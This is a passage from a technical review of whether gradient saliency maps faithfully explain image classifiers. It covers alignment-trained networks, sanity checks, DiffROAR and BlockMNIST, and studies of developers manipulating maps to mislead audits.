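Adding the same term to every logit changes neither the cross-entropy loss nor its gradient, but it can change both for squared error. Suppose the outputs are 1.1 and 0.01 for targets of 1 and 0, so the errors add up to 0.11. Adding to both outputs a function that is zero at this image but has gradient $cx$ there adds $0.22\,cx$ to the loss gradient. As $c$ grows, the cosine that GFA rewards approaches 1, but the class with the highest output stays the same at every image.

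Even with cross-entropy, losses that differ only slightly can have very different gradients. In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret add a fine ripple, $\epsilon \sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the ripple changes the loss by at most 0.001 but can change a derivative by 10. A stability test should detect the ripple, because a tiny change in $x$ reverses its slope.

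Networks trained with alignment penalties can't have relied on shared terms alone. Adding the same term to every logit leaves predictions unchanged, so an ordinary network with only that change would still have no accuracy under AutoAttack. The edge-regularised network of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did much better. But an edge pattern partly shared across the logits would explain why its logit-gradient maps followed edges more closely than its loss-gradient maps.

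The loophole affects evaluation as well as training. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (2026) proposes to score a model's robustness by how well the edges in its input gradient match the edges in the image, using one gradient per test image and no attack. If the score uses logit gradients, a term shared by all the logits can give a high score to a network that any attack can fool. The gradient of a log-probability would be safer.

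### Finding the bird

Singh and colleagues tested ART's maps by using them to find birds in photographs. The CUB dataset has 5,794 test images with a hand-drawn box around each bird. They smoothed each gradient map, fitted a box to its bright region and counted a success if this box and the hand-drawn one overlapped by at least half of their combined area. They did the same with class activation maps, which show where in the network's last layers the evidence for a class appears.

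| Network | Training | Gradient map | Class activation map | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 50.2% | 60.4% | 81.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Adversarial | 66.7% | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ART | 82.7% | 58.9% | 77.5% |
| VGG | Ordinary | 72.5% | 48.8% | 72.9% |
| VGG | ART | 76.5% | 52.9% | 74.5% |

On the ResNet-50, ART improved localisation by 32 points with gradient maps but made it slightly worse with class activation maps. If ART had taught the network to use more of the bird, one would expect both to improve. The result better fits a simpler explanation, that training changed how the gradient looks more than it changed the evidence behind the prediction. On the VGG network, both kinds of map improved by about four points, so the evidence is mixed. Class activation maps are also coarse, and a shared term can alter them too, so they are not a reliable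 ground truth.

Localisation is a poor measure of faithfulness. If a network recognises a species by its beak, its map should highlight the beak, but a localisation test would count a box around only the beak as a failure. Singh and colleagues consider it an advantage that ART's maps cover the whole object instead of only its most distinctive part. Such maps are useful for finding objects, but they can hide a network's reliance on one small feature.

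A second test on 849 flower photographs raises the same doubt. An image counted as a success if the network classified it correctly and a mask made from the map overlapped the flower by at least half. With Integrated Gradients, ART succeeded on 60% of the images and adversarial training on 42%. With plain gradients, the figures were 32% and 25%. Flowers are often brighter than their surroundings, which raises their scores in Integrated Gradients, so part of that method's higher success rates may come from the photographs themselves.

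### Edge detectors and random networks

An edge detector's output can look like a convincing explanation of a classifier's decision, even though it does not depend on the classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared edge maps with saliency maps for an ImageNet network and found some of them strikingly similar. They concluded that looking at a map is a poor way to tell whether it depends on the model, and proposed two tests that do not rely on visual inspection.

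"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses two tests to check whether a map depends on what a network has learned. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the top. The other trains a network on shuffled labels until it has memorised over 95% of them. A map that explains what a network has learned should change in both cases. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same map from random weights as from learned ones.

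After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost immediately. The outline remained visible because the method multiplies by the image, even though the map had lost the information from the network.

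Edge regularisation trains a network's gradient to match the output of an edge detector, so a map's resemblance to edges is not evidence that the map is informative. Training on shuffled labels would be a better test than randomising the weights, which would destroy the alignment whether or not the map was informative. An image or edge target doesn't depend on the labels, so a network could learn to match it equally well with shuffled ones. If the resulting maps looked the same as those of a network trained on the correct labels, they would explain nothing about how the network assigns classes.

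The outcome of these tests also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) uses pictures of two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and compares a network trained to name the shape with one trained to name the digit. Plain gradients highlighted whichever object determined the label, and so did guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test. This design is a hard case for image alignment because a gradient that perfectly matched the picture would show both objects equally clearly in both networks, although each needs only one.

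### Whether gradients highlight the evidence

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, measured whether the pixels with the largest logit gradients really help to identify the class. Their test, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradient.
2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top $k$ per cent of pixels, and another that keeps only the bottom $k$ per cent.
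3. Train a new network on each copy and subtract the second accuracy from the first.

A random ranking scores zero on average. Retraining matters because a network that has never seen images with missing pixels may fail on them for that reason alone.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever $k$ was below 40%, meaning that the pixels with the largest gradients were less useful than those with the smallest. On Fashion-MNIST, ranking pixels by the gradients of a simple ordinary network was no better than ranking them randomly for most values of $k$. Adversarially trained networks had positive scores on all four datasets, and training against a larger budget raised the scores.

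DiffROAR shows whether the highlighted pixels contain information about the class, but not whether the original network used that information. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they could tell which part of the image a network used. Each image has two blocks, stacked in random order. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern of lines that is the same for both classes. The networks were 99.99% accurate, and blanking the pattern almost never changed a prediction, so they used only the digit.

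The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues call the ordinary networks' failure feature leakage, meaning that the map highlights places where the evidence appears in other images. To check this, they made a version of the dataset with the digit always at the top. The ordinary networks' gradients then highlighted only the top block.

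They also proved that leakage occurs in a simplified setting where each image has ten values. One of the first five, chosen at random, is 1 or −1 and gives the class, and the others are zero. A very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer can classify these images with the largest possible margin while its gradient is equally large at all five places where the signal could appear and zero at the other five. In an experiment on the same data, the gradients of an adversarially trained network highlighted only the value that carried the signal in each image.

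These results are the best evidence that robust gradients are informative. But Shah and colleagues' main experiments cover adversarial training, so they don't show that a network trained directly to have image-like gradients would pass the same tests.

### Background pixels

In BlockMNIST, the pattern of lines is part of the image, so highlighting it raises the gradient's cosine with the image, just as highlighting the digit does. A gradient perfectly aligned with the image would therefore highlight both, which is the error ordinary networks make.

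Suppose an image has an object pixel of 0.8 and a background pixel of 0.6, and the classifier correctly ignores the background. The gradient of the logit for class A is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the image. To raise that to 1, the gradient has to point along (0.8, 0.6). The network can achieve this by adding the same term to every class's logit, in which case the map highlights a pixel that doesn't affect the prediction, or it can start using the background pixel to classify. The map is then accurate, but the classifier depends on a pixel that carries no information about the class.

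ART's negative example favours the second outcome. When ART's loss is as low as possible, making any bright pixel brighter, including one in the background, increases the correct class's lead. If a picture of class B has the same background, brightening that background has to increase B's lead instead. The background would therefore strengthen whichever class the object indicates. Real ART networks only partly reach this state, so the effect may be small.

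Edge targets reward the outlines of background objects in the same way. Targets from a good diffusion model should largely avoid the problem.

### Maps chosen by whoever trains the model

A developer who wants a misleading map can train for it directly. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, fine-tuned pre-trained ImageNet networks with an added penalty on the saliency map. One version pushed the highlighted region to the border of every image. Another lowered the scores of the pixels that had originally scored highest, and a third swapped the maps for an elephant and a fire engine in pictures containing both.

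The changes carried over to images outside the training set. On a ResNet-50, suppressing the top pixels in Grad-CAM succeeded on 99.9% of 10,000 validation images, while accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.7%. Accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points across all the networks and methods. Swapping maps worked well on VGG19 but almost never on DenseNet121.

Heo and colleagues also checked whether the manipulated network had started to use different pixels. When they removed pixels in the order given by the original network's map, the original and manipulated networks lost confidence at almost the same rate. Removing pixels in the order given by the manipulated network's map had less effect than removing them at random. So the manipulated network was still using the same pixels as before, and its new map was wrong about which pixels mattered.

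In *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) explain why a developer can easily change a classifier's saliency map without changing its output on realistic data. Training determines the classifier's gradient only along the data manifold, so the developer can choose it in all other directions. The researchers prove that if the manifold has $d$ dimensions and images have $D$ values, then for any target map, some classifier agrees with the original on all realistic data and has a map whose mean squared difference from the target is at most $d/D$, after suitable scaling.

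Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a third input, tax paid, which is always 0.4 times income. It can then add

$$1000 \times (0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax})$$

to the score. This is zero for every real applicant, so no decision changes. But the gradient is now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and the decision appears to rest on finances.

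They also trained image classifiers to show the number 42 as the saliency map for every picture. The same network did this for plain gradients, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, and its accuracy changed by only about 0.2%. To prevent this, they keep only the part of the map that lies along the data manifold, which a developer can't change without changing the classifier's behaviour on real data. This made the maps considerably harder to manipulate, but estimating the manifold for CIFAR-10 took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

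### What robust training rules out

Defenders of robust gradients can reply that the bank's trick leaves the classifier very fragile. An error of 0.01 in an applicant's tax record would move the score by 10. In general, if the gradient of a class's lead has length 1 and a developer adds a misleading part of length 3 at right angles to it, the gradient's length grows to about 3.2, and an L2 attacker needs only about a third of the original budget. Robust training penalises such steep slopes, and this ties the gradient to how the classifier behaves around real images. Srinivas and colleagues add that a robust classifier's gradient should favour the signal over the distractor.

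This is a good reply for gradients of the loss or of a class's margin over the others. It doesn't work for maps of a single logit, because a developer can add the same function of the input to every logit and give that logit any map they want without changing the classifier's robustness.

Heo and colleagues moved the Grad-CAM heatmap of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to the image border while continuing the adversarial training. Accuracy on both clean and attacked images stayed about the same. Grad-CAM uses logit gradients, so the network could have moved the heatmap by adding the same term to every logit, which would leave its predictions unchanged, but the experiment doesn't show whether it did this.

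Averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image is only a partial defence. On VGG19, Heo and colleagues could produce a convincing false map under this averaging only by lowering top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the five highest scores) by about ten points. But averaging would not remove a smooth shared term. For example, the gradient of $5\|x\|^2$, averaged over noisy copies centred on $x$, is still $10x$.

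### Faithfulness tests in 2025 and 2026

Recent work treats faithfulness as a requirement separate from appearance and stability, but hasn't settled how to measure it. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) compares tests that remove or reveal pixels in order of importance, with and without retraining, and finds that they often rank map methods differently. A deliberately wrong method called Fake-CAM can beat the leading methods on some of these tests. One cause is that an image with missing pixels looks unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may have little to do with how it processes ordinary images.

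*Aligned explanations in neural networks* (2026) proposes models whose explanation directly produces the prediction. It calls such an explanation "aligned", whether or not it resembles the image. The paper also says an explanation should stay the same when the context around the relevant pixels is removed. Its example of a failure is a map that highlights a cat when the model relied on the litter box. An image-like map could easily have this flaw, and a person looking at it would have no reason to suspect it.

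Bhusal and colleagues (2026) also list faithfulness, sparsity and stability as properties of a trustworthy map. But they didn't train any network with an alignment penalty, so they didn't directly test image alignment. A dataset like BlockMNIST would be a better test of ART and edge regularisation than the pixel-removal tests, because the correct answer is known in advance. Comparing each network's logit maps with its log-probability maps on the same images would show how much of the image-like structure comes from a shared term.
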